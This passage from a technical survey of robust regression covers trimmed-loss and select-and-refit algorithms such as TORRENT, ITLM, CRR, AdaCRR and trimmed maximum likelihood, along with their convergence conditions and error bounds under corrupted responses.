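| 1.4 | 71% | 21% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 46% | 3% | 9% |
| 1.8 | 23% | 0% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Running one round per start is clearly worthwhile even though it leaves time for fewer starts, but adding a second round did slightly worse here because it reduced the number of starts further. Two rounds still failed in 42% of the samples at a slope of 1.4, even though about 17 of every 900 random subsets of 36 points contain no outliers, so a shortage of clean subsets does not explain the failures. Fitting 36 parameters to 36 noisy points matches the points exactly but estimates the parameters inaccurately, so even a start from a clean subset can be too far from the clean model for the rounds to reach it.

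The first row probably has another cause. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai give 1.02 as the maximum bias of LTS in large samples when 10% of the data are bad. Outliers with a slope of 1.0 can therefore make the exact minimizer fit them instead of the clean data, and a better search would only find that wrong fit more often. The seven points from Zuo's article are a small example of the same problem. More starts help only when the clean model has the lower trimmed loss and the algorithm has missed it.

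Random starts can also fail to find a correct answer almost every time. *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* (2006) presents a dataset on which R's LTS procedure succeeds with probability below 0.0001.

### Other robust fitting methods

Several well-known methods resemble select-and-refit but differ in what they minimize or in how they treat the bad points.

Huber regression keeps all the points and uses a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. The loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima, but distant points still affect the fit and one leverage point can ruin it. The penalized LTS that Meng and colleagues solve uses a loss that becomes constant beyond a threshold, so distant points stop affecting the fit, but the problem is non-convex.

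Iteratively reweighted least squares repeats a weighted fit, computing each point's weight from its current residual. A full-refit round in linear regression is one such fit, with a weight of one for the h points with the lowest losses and zero for the rest. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai used weights that decline smoothly to zero and a different robust objective. Their program took one such step per start and about the same computing time, and it never ended near the outliers at a slope of 1.4.

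RANSAC, a method common in computer vision, also fits models to small random subsets. It scores each model by how many points lie within a fixed distance of it, so the user chooses a distance instead of a trim fraction. The basic version has no select-and-refit rounds.

Expectation-maximization also alternates, between estimating which component of a mixture produced each point and refitting the components. Shen and Sanghavi point out that expectation-maximization needs a model for all the data, including the bad points, whereas select-and-refit ignores the loss of the points it discards and doesn't need to model where they came from.

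## When the rounds reach the clean model

In the five-point example, a single wrong response at x = 10 kept the rounds from reaching the clean model, but with one at x = 5 they still reached it. Bhatia and colleagues give a condition on the inputs that prevents such failures in linear regression when only the responses are corrupted. If it holds, the adversary can change any responses up to a share β, to any values, and the rounds still reach the clean model. To their knowledge, this was the first rigorous finite-sample analysis of this kind of algorithm.

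### TORRENT and its variants

TORRENT is the select-and-refit loop with squared residuals. It starts with every point in the kept set. The versions differ only in how they update the model:

- TORRENT-FC ("fully corrective") fits least squares to the kept set, so its first model is the ordinary fit to all the data.
- TORRENT-GD takes one gradient step on the kept set. This is much cheaper per round, but it needs more rounds, especially when the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others.
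- TORRENT-HYB takes gradient steps while many points are still entering and leaving the kept set, and switches to full refits once the set is stable.
- TORRENT-HD handles problems with more parameters than data points, where only a few of the true parameters are nonzero. Its refit limits the number of nonzero parameters.

### A condition on every subset

For a set S of points, let M(S) = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over S. For a unit vector v, vᵀM(S)v equals Σ(xᵢᵀv)², which measures how much the inputs in S vary in the direction v. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of M(S) are the minimum and maximum of this sum over all directions v.

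Bhatia and colleagues define two constants for each share γ of the data:

- λ_γ is the smallest eigenvalue of M(S) for the worst set S of γn points. They call a positive lower bound of this kind subset strong convexity.
- Λ_γ is the largest eigenvalue of M(S) for the set of γn points that makes it largest. The corresponding upper bound is subset strong smoothness.

The theorem for TORRENT-FC uses λ_(1−β), which tells us how firmly even the worst possible kept set determines the model, and Λ_β, which tells us how much influence any βn points can have together. If there is no noise, β is at least ε, and

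(1 + √2) · Λ_β / λ_(1−β) < 1,

then the error falls at least geometrically and the model converges to w*. The condition involves only the inputs, so it covers every w* and every choice of wrong responses, including those of an adaptive adversary. The units of the inputs don't matter either. An invertible linear transformation of the inputs leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged, so it is enough if the condition holds after some such transformation.

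Gradient steps do depend on the units, so the theorem for TORRENT-GD has no such allowance. Among other conditions, it requires λ_(1−β) to be at least three quarters of Λ_(1−β), which means every large subset must be spread almost equally in all directions. TORRENT-HYB converges for any sequence of gradient steps and refits if twice the product of their two shrinkage factors is below one.

### Why the corruption shrinks

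The proof for TORRENT-FC follows one quantity, the amount of corruption still in the fit. Let Bₜ² be the sum of bᵢ² over the kept set Sₜ. The least-squares fit to this set is

wₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ = w* + M(Sₜ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢbᵢ,

with both sums over Sₜ. Clean points have bᵢ = 0 and drop out of the last sum, so the error e = wₜ₊₁ − w* comes entirely from the bad points that are still in the kept set. There are at most βn of these, so the length of Σ xᵢbᵢ is at most √Λ_β · Bₜ. Multiplying by M(Sₜ)⁻¹ makes a vector shorter by a factor of at least λ_(1−β). Therefore

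‖e‖ ≤ (√Λ_β / λ_(1−β)) · Bₜ.

The selection step then limits how much corruption can survive into the next round. Under the new model, a clean point has residual −xᵢᵀe and a bad point has residual bᵢ − xᵢᵀe. Because β is at least ε, there are at least as many clean points as places in the kept set. The new kept set has the lowest total loss of any set of its size, so its loss is no larger than that of all the clean points together. Clean points that were kept appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

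Σ (bᵢ − xᵢᵀe)² over the kept bad points ≤ Σ (xᵢᵀe)² over the dropped clean points.

The corruption in the kept points can therefore be no larger than the current model's own errors would allow.

Write ρ for Λ_β/λ_(1−β). Expanding the left side, leaving out the positive term Σ(xᵢᵀe)² and inserting the bound on ‖e‖ gives

Bₜ₊₁² ≤ ρ²Bₜ² + 2ρBₜBₜ₊₁.

Solving this quadratic inequality gives Bₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + √2)ρBₜ. If (1 + √2)ρ < 1, Bₜ shrinks geometrically and ‖e‖ shrinks with it. After finitely many rounds, Bₜ is smaller than the smallest nonzero |bᵢ|. The kept set then contains no bad points, and the next refit returns w* exactly.

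The constant 1 + √2 is a little larger than necessary. Applying the triangle inequality to the comparison of bad and clean points gives Bₜ₊₁ ≤ 2ρBₜ, so the proof also works when 2ρ is below one. The calculations below use the published constant.

### The condition on small datasets

For a line through the origin, M(S) is the sum of x² over S, so we can check the condition by hand. The table assumes one wrong response and one discarded point per round.

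| Inputs | Λ_β | λ_(1−β) | (1 + √2)Λ_β/λ_(1−β) | Do the rounds recover the slope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 100 | 30 | 8.05 | Not if the wrong response is at 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 25 | 30 | 2.01 | Always |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | Always |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for both five-point datasets, but the rounds get trapped on only one of them.

In this simple setting, a wrong response at xⱼ has the largest residual in the first fit exactly when the sum of x² over the other points exceeds |xⱼ| times the largest |x| among them. With the wrong response at x = 5, the sum is 30 and the product is 5 × 4 = 20, so the first round discards it. At x = 10, the sum is still 30 but the product is 40, so the first round discards (4, 4) instead.

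Four equal inputs satisfy the condition. Suppose the responses are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The first fit is their mean, 2, which leaves residuals of 1 at the clean points and 3 at the bad one. The algorithm drops the bad point, and the next fit is 1. The theorem implies the same result without any residuals being computed. The only bad point has a corruption of 4, and at most 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 can remain after one selection, so the algorithm must have dropped that point.

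Equal inputs are the most favorable case. In any direction v, the βn points with the largest (xᵢᵀv)² account for at least a share β of the total, so the others account for at most 1 − β. The ratio Λ_β/λ_(1−β) is therefore at least β/(1 − β), and no dataset can satisfy the condition once β reaches 1/(2 + √2), or 29.3%.

### From 1.5% in the theorem to 40% in the experiments

For Gaussian inputs, Bhatia and colleagues state that the condition holds with high probability when β is below 1/65, about 1.5%, and n is at least a constant multiple of d. Their written proof covers only β below 1/190, about 0.5%, and they attribute the larger bound to more careful estimates of the same quantities. For the broader class of sub-Gaussian inputs, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, some positive corruption rate is always tolerable, but the rate depends on the distribution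 in a complicated way.

In an experiment with 50,000 parameters and around 40% of responses corrupted, TORRENT-HYB was more than 20 times faster than the best solver for the competing L1 method and had a lower error. The L1 method estimates the parameters and corruptions together and penalizes the sum of their absolute values. In tests with few nonzero parameters, TORRENT-HD recovered w* perfectly with up to 70% of responses corrupted.

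Some of the gap comes from loose estimates in the proof. For a very large Gaussian sample, λ_(1−β)/n approaches (1 − β) − 2cφ(c), which is the formula for the efficiency of LTS, and Λ_β/n approaches one minus this number. At β = 1/65, the limit of Λ_β/n is about 0.12, but the proof's bound is 0.71. With the exact limits, the condition holds for β up to about 5.4%. This supports the published 1/65, but it also means better estimates of Λ_β and λ_(1−β) could not bring the theorem near 40%.

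The rest of the gap comes from the adversary. Bhatia and colleagues chose the corrupted points at random and drew each corruption uniformly from a range five times as wide as that of the clean responses. Such errors largely cancel in the first fit, and the large ones are easy to spot. TORRENT's recovery error fell as the corruptions grew larger. Recovery at 70% corruption is itself evidence of a weak adversary, since no algorithm can guarantee recovery when an adaptive adversary corrupts 50% of the data.

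A calculation for large Gaussian samples shows how much it matters which points the adversary corrupts. Suppose the adversary picks a unit vector v and adds xᵢᵀv to a quarter of the responses, so that these points fit w* + v exactly. There is no noise, and β is also 25%. The adversary picks the points either at random or by taking those with the largest |xᵢᵀv|. The table shows how far the model has moved from w* toward w* + v in each case.

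| | Random points | Points with the largest \|xᵢᵀv\| |
|---|---|---|
| First fit, to all the data | 25% | 72% |
| After one round | 2% | 82% |
| After two rounds | under 0.01% | 91% |

When the bad points are chosen at random, the model quickly reaches w*. In the other case it stays at 91%, and the rounds keep every bad point and discard only clean ones. The exact LTS minimizer would still recover w*, because the clean model fits three quarters of the data perfectly. The rounds fail because the bad points, though only a quarter of the data, account for 72% of the total Σ(xᵢᵀv)² and dominate the first fit.

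A better proof could close at most part of the gap, because TORRENT-FC fails against this simple adaptive adversary at 25% corruption, although it tolerates about 40% when the corruption is random. The same attack does not succeed at 20%, but a better-designed one might. For large Gaussian samples, the lowest corruption rate at which an adaptive adversary can defeat TORRENT-FC is therefore between 5.4% and 25%.

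### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

ITLM is the same loop for a general loss. Shen and Sanghavi analyze it for models of the form

clean points: y = ω(zᵀθ*) + noise
bad points: y = r + noise

where z is a vector of known features computed from the input, ω is a known increasing function called the link, and r is whatever response the corruption produced. In a neural network, z could be the output of the last hidden layer, if training left all the earlier layers fixed. The loss is the squared difference between y and ω(zᵀθ). With ω(u) = u, this is linear regression on the features.

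The proof for TORRENT follows the corruption in the kept set and always allows for the largest possible number of bad points. Shen and Sanghavi follow the distance from θₜ to θ* directly and use the number of bad points that are actually in the kept set. Call this number mₜ. For the linear model with full refits, their one-round bound is

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ κₜ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + noise terms, with κₜ = 2√2 · Λ(mₜ)/λ(h).

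Here Λ(m) is the largest eigenvalue over all sets of m points, and λ(h) is the smallest eigenvalue over all sets of h points. These are the same constants as before, except that they use numbers of points instead of shares and are computed from z instead of x.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. As in TORRENT, bad points that remain in the kept set are what pulls the refit away from θ*. Each one pulls in proportion to its residual under θ*.
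2. We can split that residual into the point's residual under the current model θₜ and the difference between the predictions of θₜ and θ*. The second part is small if θₜ is close to θ*.
3. The first part is small because the point passed the selection. If β is at least ε, there are at least as many dropped clean points as kept bad ones, so we can pair each kept bad point with a dropped clean point whose loss is at least as high. Apart from noise, the loss of a clean point is due only to the error in θₜ.

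Both parts therefore shrink as θₜ approaches θ*. The noise terms do not shrink, and they leave an error that more data cannot remove.

### Arbitrary and random responses

The next result turns this bound into a rate of convergence. It assumes that the user discards more than the corrupted share (β > ε), that the sample size is at least of order d log d, and that the share of clean points is above some threshold.

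If the bad responses are arbitrary, κₜ is at most one half, so the error, apart from noise, at least halves in every round (linear convergence). Shen and Sanghavi give no number for the required share of clean points, but for large Gaussian samples the formula for κₜ gives a value as low as one half only when ε is at most about 2%. Against an adaptive adversary, the theorem therefore covers about as little corruption as the one for TORRENT.

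Convergence is faster if the bad responses are random and have nothing to do with the inputs. The bound is then

κₜ ≤ c · max(√(‖θₜ − θ*‖² + σ²), (log n)/n)

where σ is the noise level and c is a constant. When there is little noise, κₜ is roughly proportional to the current error, so the next error is proportional to the square of the current one. If the constant were one, errors would go from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, while halving would take about ten rounds to cover the same distance.

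The reason is that a better model also makes a better selection. Suppose 300 of 1,000 points have random responses, and their residuals are roughly standard normal. A random residual lies within δ of zero with probability about 0.8δ when δ is small. If the cutoff for the kept set is at a residual of 0.1, about 24 of the 300 bad points fall inside it by chance. Once the model is ten times as accurate and the cutoff is 0.01, only two or three do. An adversary that chooses the responses can instead place all 300 inside the cutoff.

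This argument requires the cutoff to fall as the model improves, so β must exceed ε. With ε = 30% and β = 35%, the kept set holds at most 65 of every 70 clean points, so the cutoff cannot be higher than about the 93rd percentile of the clean losses. That percentile falls in proportion to the model's error. With β = ε, a perfect selection would have to include every clean point, even the one with the most extreme residual.

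Random responses also leave a good starting model. They contain no information about θ*, so for standard Gaussian features the fit to all the data is close to (1 − ε)θ*. This fit has the right direction but is too short, with an error of about ε‖θ*‖.

Shen and Sanghavi tested this case with 1,000 points and 100 parameters. They gave the bad responses the same distribution as the clean ones, so a response's value alone couldn't show whether it was bad. The error fell faster than linearly until it reached the noise level. The results depended little on the exact trim fraction, especially when most of the data was clean. Full refits and single gradient steps both recovered θ* closely once enough of the data was clean.

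In *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming*, Yuan and Liang (2020) assume that each point comes from its own distribution and that the distributions share only the parameter to be estimated, rather than dividing points into clean and bad. They analyze iterative trimming for mean estimation and linear regression, and find that the number of rounds it needs grows only logarithmically.

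### Monotone link functions

For a link that is not a straight line, Shen and Sanghavi analyze a version that takes one gradient step on the whole kept set per round. They assume that the slope of ω always lies between two positive numbers a and b. Apart from noise, each round then multiplies the error by at most

1 − c₁η(a² − κₜb²)

where η is the step size and c₁ is a constant. The error shrinks only if κₜ is below a²/b², so a link whose slope varies a lot can tolerate fewer bad points in the kept set. For arbitrary responses the theorem guarantees only that κₜ is at most one half, which is enough if b is less than about 1.4 times a. In their test of a nonlinear link the slope was 1 for negative values and 1.2 for positive ones, well within this range.

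The logistic function, which classifiers use to turn a score into a probability, does not satisfy the assumption. Its slope approaches zero for large positive and negative scores, so it has no positive lower bound a. Even if all the scores stayed between −2 and 2, the slope would vary from 0.105 to 0.25, and κₜ would have to be below 0.18. Classifiers also usually minimize a different loss from the one in the theorems. The theorems therefore don't cover the image classifiers on which Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM.

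### Several linear models in one dataset

Sometimes the bad points follow a linear model of their own. In mixed linear regression, each point belongs to one of several linear models, called components, and we don't know which. If we keep fewer points than one component contains, the rounds can converge to that component, even if it doesn't contain a majority of the points. Points from all the other components then count as bad data.

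A data set has four points on the line y = x, at inputs 1 to 4, and four on y = −x at the same inputs. Each round keeps three of the eight. Starting from a slope of 0.2, the first round keeps (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 2), and the refit gives a slope of 0.67. The next round keeps (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the slope becomes 1. Starting from −0.2, the rounds reach −1 in the same way. The trimmed loss is zero at both slopes, so it can't be used to choose between them. Fitting all eight points gives a starting slope of zero, and the outcome then depends on how the program breaks ties.

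Shen and Sanghavi's theorem for this setting assumes Gaussian features in every component. The factor κₜ now depends on θₜ's distance to the target component divided by its distance to the nearest other component. This ratio has to be small enough at the start, so convergence is local. A smaller kept share may require a start closer to the target component, since the points outside that component outnumber the kept ones and more of them will fit the model by chance.

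A small group of bad points that follows its own linear model also counts as a component. If these points are a random fraction ε of the data, the first fit, which uses all the data, lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean model to the bad points' model, so it is closer to the clean model whenever ε is below one half. An adversary who chooses which points to corrupt can reverse this. The attack on a quarter of the responses created a second component with model w* + v, and the first fit landed closer to that model than to w*. The theorem does not apply to that attack because the adversary chose the points with the largest |xᵢᵀv|, which left the inputs within each component non-Gaussian.

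*Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2019), a follow-up that allows arbitrary corruptions on top of the mixture, gives a more detailed version of the local result for data without noise. The factor by which the error shrinks depends on the number of points from other components that the selection lets in and on the number of corrupted points. The first number falls as the model approaches its target, but the second need not, so convergence is faster than linear without corruptions and linear with them. The required sample size grows in proportion to the number of components, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the earlier guarantees the paper compares with could require exponentially many points.

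In their analysis, the best number of gradient steps between selections grows with the logarithm of one over the distance to the target. When the model is far from the target, the selection is still poor, so repeating it often helps. As the model gets closer, most of the kept points are correctly chosen, and a longer fit makes better use of them.

Finding all the components is much harder than converging to a nearby one. Even with two components, the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that there is probably no efficient algorithm for all cases. Shen and Sanghavi therefore add a search for starting points:

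1. Estimate the subspace that contains all the component parameter vectors. For standard Gaussian inputs without corruption, the main directions of the vectors yᵢxᵢ provide it.
2. Cover a sphere in this subspace with a fine grid of starting models.
3. Run the select-and-refit rounds from randomly chosen grid points until one run ends at a model that fits a large enough share of the data almost perfectly.
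4. Accept that model as a component and search for the next one.

The subspace has about as many dimensions as there are components, usually far fewer than the number of parameters, so the grid is much smaller than one over all possible models. The grid's size still grows exponentially with the number of components. If some points are corrupted, estimating the subspace also takes on the order of d² points instead of d.

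An older method, alternating minimization, fits all the components at once by assigning each point to the model that fits it best and then refitting every model. *Alternating Minimization Converges Super-Linearly for Mixed Linear Regression* (2020) shows that with two components and a good start, the error after each iteration is at most proportional to the previous error raised to the power 3/2. Alternating minimization needs a good starting model for both components, whereas trimming needs one only for the component it recovers. Neither method identifies which component is clean. The search by Shen and Sanghavi accepts any model that fits enough points, so a user who suspects that an attacker planted one of the components has to identify it by other means.

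## The error left by noise, and methods that reduce it

TORRENT recovers w* exactly only if the clean responses contain no noise. With noise, its estimate stops some distance from w*, and in some settings a larger sample does not bring it closer.

### How noise affects the selection

Suppose a clean point has noise ξᵢ and the current model has error e = w − w*. The point's residual is ξᵢ − xᵢᵀe, which is smallest in absolute value when ξᵢ is close to xᵢᵀe. The kept set therefore contains too many points whose noise is close to xᵢᵀe, and the next fit reproduces part of the current error.

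This happens even when none of the data is bad. For large samples with Gaussian inputs and noise, each round multiplies a small error by 2cφ(c)/(1 − β), where c and φ are defined as in the efficiency formula for LTS. The factor is 0.56 when β is 20% and 0.86 when β is 50%. Without noise, a single refit to clean points would remove the error. On clean data the rounds still approach w* as the sample grows, and the only lasting drawback is the loss of efficiency.

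Corruptions about as large as the noise can cause unavoidable error. Suppose we want to estimate a mean from responses with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.25σ share about 90% of their probability, so an adaptive adversary who may change 10% of the responses can make a sample from one look like a clean sample from the other. As with the one-half limit, any algorithm must then be wrong in one of the two cases, here by at least σ/8, however large the sample. For a small corrupted fraction ε, the same argument shows that no method can guarantee an error below about 1.25εσ against this adversary.

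### ITLM with more data

Shen and Sanghavi prove a bound for one round of ITLM that contains two noise terms. The first is roughly σ√(d log n / n) and vanishes as the sample grows. The second is proportional to √κₜ · σ, where κₜ is the factor by which the round shrinks the error, and it remains however large the sample is. For arbitrary responses, this second term leaves an error of order σ. For random responses, κₜ falls to about the size of σ, so the bound leaves an error of order σ^(3/2).

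Shen and Sanghavi tested whether the error left by noise is real or only a weakness of the proof. They returned to their setup with random responses, increased the number of points, and compared ITLM with a fit to the clean points alone, averaging over 100 runs. With σ = 1, the clean fit's error kept falling as the number of points grew, but ITLM's error stopped falling. With σ = 0.1, the two errors were close up to about 25,000 points, and they expect a gap to appear only in larger samples. Results were similar with full refits and single gradient steps, and also for a mixture of two linear models.

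We can calculate where the rounds end for very large samples. Let 30% of the responses be random and β be 35%, with standard Gaussian features and a θ* of length one, as in the experiment.

| Noise σ | Cutoff for the residual | Bad points in the kept set | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 22% | about 0.90 θ* |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 4% | about 0.9997 θ* |

The kept set has to include most of the clean points, so the cutoff cannot fall much below the noise level, and some random responses are always kept. Random responses near zero are the most common, so the ones that are kept tend to lie slightly closer to zero than the predictions and pull the model toward zero. The pull is strong when the cutoff is wide and almost disappears when it is narrow. In this example, the remaining error is much smaller than the theorem's bound at low noise, but not zero.

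### Consistent robust regression

In 2017, Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, in *Consistent Robust Regression*, presented what they describe as the first efficient algorithm whose error goes to zero with a constant share of the responses corrupted. Their algorithm, CRR, keeps every point and tries to correct the bad responses:

1. Start with an estimated corruption of zero at every point.
2. Subtract the estimated corruptions from the responses and fit least squares to all the points.
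3. Compute the residuals of the original responses under this model.
4. Take the k largest residuals as the new estimated corruptions, set the others to zero, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

The value of k must be at least twice the true number of bad points. For Gaussian inputs, the error is then about σ√(d/n), the same rate as least squares on clean data. The running time is of order d³ + nd, up to logarithmic factors.

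Correcting responses is similar to discarding points. Subtracting a point's residual from its response gives the current model's prediction, so a corrected point no longer pulls the model away from its current fit. When the process converges, the model is the least-squares fit to the other n − k points, which have the smallest residuals. TORRENT can stop at exactly the same models if it discards k points per round.

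Consistency is possible against a weaker adversary. CRR's guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses which responses to corrupt, and by how much, without seeing the inputs, the noise or w*. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of dead pixels in a camera, which produce errors unrelated to the scene. Under the clean model, every residual is then bᵢ + ξᵢ, which doesn't depend on xᵢ. Selecting by residual therefore doesn't favor any particular inputs, and because the inputs average zero, the remaining corruptions largely cancel in the refit, leaving the model at w* apart from ordinary sampling error.

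The random responses in the ITLM experiment do not meet this condition. Replacing a response with a random number r adds a corruption of r − xᵢᵀθ*, which depends on the input, so ITLM's inconsistency does not contradict the theorem for CRR. The condition is also narrower than the general definition of an oblivious adversary, who chooses a joint distribution of inputs and responses and can therefore make the errors depend on the inputs. An intercept is also a problem because its "input" is always one and does not average zero, so the intercept shifts if many corruptions have the same sign.

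### Adaptive hard thresholding

CRR's guarantee covers only a small corruption rate, which Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, put at no more than 1%. Their own algorithm, AdaCRR, can tolerate a share of corrupted responses that approaches 100% as the sample grows, again with an oblivious adversary and Gaussian inputs. It chooses the cutoff from the data instead of discarding a fixed number of points:

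1. Split the data into batches, one for each round, and fit least squares to an extra batch to get a starting model.
2. Compute the absolute residuals of a fresh batch under the current model and sort them into intervals of equal width. The width depends on estimates of the noise and of the current error.
3. Going outward from zero, find the first interval that contains few points. For interval number j, "few" means fewer than a constant times N/(j log N), where N is the batch size.
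4. Keep every point below that interval and drop every point above it. For each point inside it, compare the residual with the interval's midpoint plus a small random shift.
5. Refit to the kept points, or take a gradient step, and repeat with narrower intervals.

A sparse interval must exist, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the counts would otherwise exceed the size of the batch. The algorithm uses this interval to protect the independence that makes oblivious corruptions cancel. It keeps a point whose corruption is far below the cutoff and drops one whose corruption is far above it, whatever the point's input. The input affects the choice only for points near the cutoff. A sparse interval ensures that there are few such points, and the random shift makes the cutoff gradual.

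AdaCRR is designed to tolerate some bad points in the fit. With the constants in the theorem and 10,000 points per batch, the cutoff never falls below about 34σ, so corruptions of 20σ are kept. This does no lasting harm if the corruptions are unrelated to the inputs, but an adaptive adversary could choose corruptions of that size that all push the model in the same direction.

The error is of order σ/(1 − ε) · √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, after a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically. This error is nearly the smallest possible. The method tolerates a corruption rate of up to 1 − C/log log n for some constant C. This limit approaches 100% very slowly as n grows. If C were 1, it would be 62% for a million points and 70% for a trillion. A different setting raises the limit to 1 − C/log n, which would be 93% for a million points if C were again 1, but the error is somewhat larger.

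Suggala and colleagues use a one-parameter example with no noise to show that discarding a fixed share of the data can fail. The true slope is zero, the inputs are standard normal, and the adversary adds 1 to the responses of 80% of the points. They prove that TORRENT can get stuck far from zero when it discards 80% of the points. By a large-sample calculation, rounds that start at a slope of 1 end near 0.8. But TORRENT usually starts from least squares on all the data, which gives a slope close to zero here, and from there the first selection already separates the clean points from the bad ones. The example therefore shows that bad fixed points exist, but not that TORRENT would reach one from its usual start.

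AdaCRR needs an upper bound on σ, though not the corruption rate, and its guaranteed error grows with that bound. Suggala and colleagues say it is unclear whether σ can be estimated in advance and suggest using prior knowledge or cross-validation. The method also works for noise with very heavy tails if we count the extreme values as corruptions. With Cauchy noise, which has no mean or variance, the error still falls at nearly the rate √(d/n).

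### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Against an adaptive adversary, the aim is to reduce the error from order σ toward the unavoidable εσ. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary select-and-refit rounds nearly achieve this. The paper also extends the result from linear regression to other generalized linear models, in which a linear score xᵀθ determines the distribution of the response. Examples are Poisson regression for counts and binomial regression for the number of successes in m trials.

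The loss of a point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its response. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Permanently remove the share ε of points with the largest absolute responses, and start from θ = 0.
2. Among the remaining points, keep the share 1 − 2ε of the original data with the lowest loss.
3. Refit by maximum likelihood on the kept points. For Poisson and binomial regression, limit the length of θ to a known bound.
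4. Stop when a refit improves the average log-likelihood by less than a small tolerance, and otherwise return to step 2.

For Poisson regression, the theorem sets the algorithm's ε to twice the true corruption rate.

| Model | Error, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with Gaussian noise | σ ε log(1/ε) |
| Poisson regression | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) |
| Binomial regression with m trials | ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε) / m) |

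The adversary may inspect the data and replace any εn responses. The theorems require ε to be below some unspecified constant, inputs with sub-Gaussian tails, and a sample size of at least order d/ε². At that size, the ordinary sampling error in linear regression is about σε, so the corruption accounts for most of the remaining error.

The proof shows that the algorithm stops only where the likelihood is nearly flat in the direction of θ*, and that every such point is close to θ*. For linear regression, a rough calculation explains the rate. Once the model is fairly accurate, the cutoff for the residuals is about σ√log(1/ε), where the tails of the noise begin. At most εn bad points remain below the cutoff, and even the most extreme inputs they could have in some direction are typically about √log(1/ε) in size. Multiplying the number of bad points by the sizes of their residuals and inputs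 gives a total pull of about nσε log(1/ε). The clean points balance this pull when the error is about σε log(1/ε).

For linear regression at ε = 1%, ignoring constants throughout, the earlier results for TORRENT and ITLM leave an error of σ. A later analysis of the same kind of trimming reduced this to σ√ε, or 0.1σ, and Awasthi and colleagues reduce it to 0.046σ. The best previous result they cite, for Huber regression, is σε√log(1/ε), or 0.021σ. The lower bound is σε, or 0.01σ. Trimming is therefore close to optimal, but Huber regression has a slightly better guarantee when the inputs are clean. If the adversary can also change inputs, the method of Awasthi and colleagues requires knowing the covariance of the clean inputs and filtering out abnormal inputs first.

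With m = 1, the result for binomial regression applies to logistic regression with the loss that classifiers normally use, a case that ITLM's theorems do not cover. The stronger guarantee comes with a weaker bound on the number of rounds. For linear regression with σ of at least one, the bound is of order 1/ε², or 10,000 at ε = 1%, while TORRENT's error shrinks geometrically.

### Selection inside stochastic gradient descent

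All these algorithms compute the loss of every point in the dataset, or in a large batch, in each round. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead updates the model using one or a few randomly drawn points, so selecting among those takes less computation. In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) draw k points at a time and take a gradient step on the one with the lowest current loss. With k = 1 this is ordinary SGD. They analyze the method for sums of convex losses and test it on linear regression and small neural networks.

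If every bad point has a higher loss than every clean one, a bad point is selected only when all k sampled points are bad. With 20% bad data, the chance of this is about 0.8% for k = 3 and 0.03% for k = 5. But the model also learns least from the lowest-loss point. For squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the residual, so a larger k means smaller steps.

In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) draw k points at each step, discard the share β with the highest losses, and take a gradient step on one of the rest, chosen at random. This softens the minimum-loss rule, which is the special case where only one point is kept. Discarding none gives ordinary SGD. Their analysis depends on how k compares with s, the number of bad points in the whole dataset.

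When the sample size k is larger than the number of corruptions s, the proof requires s to be smaller than both βk and (1 − β)k, so k must exceed 2s. Both the kept and discarded parts of every sample then contain clean points. The discarded clean points limit the cutoff, because the cutoff is no higher than their average loss, and their losses are at most proportional to the squared distance between the current model and the clean one. A bad point that is kept has a loss below the cutoff, and for smooth, nonnegative losses a low loss implies a small gradient. A step on a bad point can therefore increase the error only by a limited factor.

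There must also be enough kept clean points to determine the model. If there are, and their pull outweighs that of the bad points, the expected squared error shrinks geometrically to zero. Suppose 100 of 10,000 points are bad and the model is a cubic polynomial, which any four clean points determine. The counting conditions require k to be a little over 500 at β = 20%, and 208 at β = 50%. If a fixed share of the data is bad, however, k must grow in proportion to n.

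The theorem assumes that the clean model has zero loss at every clean point, which rules out noise. Haddock and colleagues expect noise to leave a limited error at worst. The requirement on the clean points' pull is also strict. Even for estimating a single mean with k = n, where all the losses have the same curvature, it can hold only if less than 20% of the data is bad. Haddock and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments do not meet this requirement.

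**Samples smaller than the number of corruptions.** Such a sample may consist entirely of bad points, so the proof assumes that the probability π of using a bad point for a gradient step is small, that the gradients of selected bad points have a bounded mean square, and that steps on clean points make progress on average. The squared error then shrinks to a floor proportional to π instead of to zero.

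If every bad loss exceeds every clean loss and β is larger than ε, then π is at most exp(−2k(β − ε)²). With β ten percentage points above ε, the bound is 14% for k = 100 and 0.005% for k = 500. The theorem also requires π to be below roughly 2ημ, where η is the step size and μ measures the progress of clean steps. With the same gap between β and ε, η = 0.001 and μ = 1, k would have to be over 300. This requirement is partly due to a looser inequality in the proof. The assumption that every bad loss exceeds every clean loss is more restrictive, since a single bad point with a low loss violates it.

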